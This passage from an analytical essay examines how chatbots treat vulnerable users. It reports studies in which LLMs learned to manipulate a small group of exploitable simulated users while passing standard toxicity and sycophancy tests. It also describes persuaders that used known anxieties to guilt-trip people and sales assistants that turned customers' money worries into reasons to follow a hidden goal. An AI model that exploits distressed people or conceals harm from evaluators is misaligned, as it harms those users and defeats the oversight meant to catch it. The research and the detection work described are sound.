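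The classifier's mistakes also matter less to an attacker than to a defender. The company fails to protect the 60,000 susceptible people the classifier misses, but a fraudster with the 380,000 flagged names doesn't need them. An automated scam would waste only a few messages on each of the 240,000 people flagged by mistake. A classifier too inaccurate to protect people well could therefore still be useful to a fraudster who stole it.

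Profiles are dangerous even if nobody steals them. Helberger and colleagues argue that a company makes its customers vulnerable just by holding profiles of what persuades them, even if it never uses those profiles. The company may later change its business model, run short of money, or sell the data to a less careful owner. That owner would probably gain more from knowing whom to approach than from knowing what to say, because tailoring a message adds so little to its persuasiveness.

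A company can reduce this risk by inferring only what a particular safeguard needs and deleting it after the conversation. But the company then lacks the long record that would make its classifier more accurate.

### Chatbots that adapt to vulnerable users

LLMs can recognise and exploit weaknesses during a conversation, so someone who wants to exploit vulnerable people may not need a list of them. Three studies found this behaviour, but all three simulated the users, so they don't show how real people respond.

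Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small LLM, Llama 3 8B, to earn approving ratings from users simulated by other LLMs. In therapy-like conversations, most of these users approved of sound advice, but a minority approved when the chatbot encouraged a harmful wish, such as taking drugs. The model learned to encourage that minority and advise everyone else normally, even when the minority was only 2% of users. Nobody had instructed it to look for these users, but it learned to do so because treating them differently earned the best ratings.

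Standard tests would have missed the problem. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on tests for toxic language and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with users). A test that averages over typical users can't easily detect harm to such a small group.

In *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), one LLM tried to persuade another that played a person with a particular weakness, such as anxiety or a fear of conflict. Sometimes the researchers told the persuader about the weakness. An LLM judge scored the persuader's use of unethical tactics from 0 to 2. When the persuader's goal was ethically neutral, knowing the weakness raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for manipulative emotional appeals from 1.29 to 1.77 and for guilt-tripping from 0.70 to 1.28. The models are now old, but the result suggests that profile-based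 protection could backfire. A company that tells its sales chatbot which customers are anxious, so that it will treat them gently, may be helping it exploit their anxiety.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 more recent LLMs as customer service assistants. In one scenario, an airline customer says money is extremely tight and asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The assistant recommended the refund all 20 times when it had no hidden goal. When it was instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

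For each model and scenario, the researchers set the hidden goal to the option that the model had not recommended on its own. They then compared customers who mentioned a vulnerability with otherwise identical customers who said the opposite, for example that money was no problem. The table shows how much more the hidden goal increased exploitation of the first group's situation, averaged over nine open-source models:

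| What the customer mentions | Extra exploitation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Money is very tight | +10.4 |
| Feeling too anxious to think straight | +6.7 |
| Having nobody to talk to about the decision | No detectable effect |
| Not understanding the subject | −3.4 |

Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money worries to promote the hidden goal. The newest Gemini model did so more than the open-source average, by 21.6 points for money worries and 19.4 for distress, but two newer GPT models did not. GPT-6.1-sol almost never promoted the goal, and GPT-5.4-mini exploited customers' circumstances less when the customers were short of money.

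A company that switched to a model that doesn't exploit distress would protect distressed customers without having to know who they were. It could also monitor the chatbot's replies. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors that distinguished exploitative sales pitches from ordinary ones with 79% accuracy using the chatbot's reply alone, and 83% using the customer's message as well.

On replies from open-source models, these detectors missed 15% to 29% of exploitative pitches to customers who had mentioned a vulnerability, compared with 8% to 16% of those to other customers. The researchers think this may be because a comforting reply and an exploitative one both mention the customer's trouble. The detectors also did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data.

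Profiles would help find such failures. Before releasing a chatbot, a company could test it on thousands of simulated customers who are grieving, in debt, very young or easily led, and compare how it treats them with how it treats everyone else. This would use what researchers know about vulnerability without profiling any real person.

### Children and people in crisis

The best argument for profile-based protection is that treating everyone alike can fail those who need the most help. Helberger and colleagues cite critics who say that a definition of vulnerability broad enough to include everyone hides the needs of particular groups. In the example, susceptible people still shift by 3 points when a safeguard covers everyone, which is as far as other people shifted with no safeguard.

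Children are the clearest case for sorting users by profile. Age is a definite fact that changes predictably and doesn't depend on the topic of conversation, so a profile of it stays accurate longer than a profile of persuadability. A chatbot suitable for a ten-year-old would deny adults things they may reasonably want, such as frank talk about sex, while the harm of leaving out the safeguards falls mostly on children. These two conditions make targeting better than applying the safeguards to everyone, and neither depends on children being easier to persuade. Some age estimates will still be wrong, but adults can correct the mistake by proving their age, as they can with ChatGPT.

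People in crisis need a different approach, because a crisis can begin overnight. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues had an LLM rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or a risk to someone's safety. The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often the conversation risked distorting their beliefs or leading them to act against their own values. This is a correlation, and it may be inflated because the same LLM rated both vulnerability and risk from the same text. But the conversations were real, and the result supports paying special attention to those in which the user seems vulnerable.

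Even a very good classifier would mostly raise false alarms. If it correctly sorted 95% of conversations with signs of a severe crisis and 95% of those without, it would flag about 53,000 in every million, and only 6% of those flagged would involve a severe crisis. That would be too unreliable for locking accounts or calling the police, but good enough for a brief response, such as asking whether the person is safe, mentioning a helpline and stopping any sales pitch. A person who isn't in crisis would lose a few seconds, and the company wouldn't have to store anything about her, because it would be responding to what she had just written.
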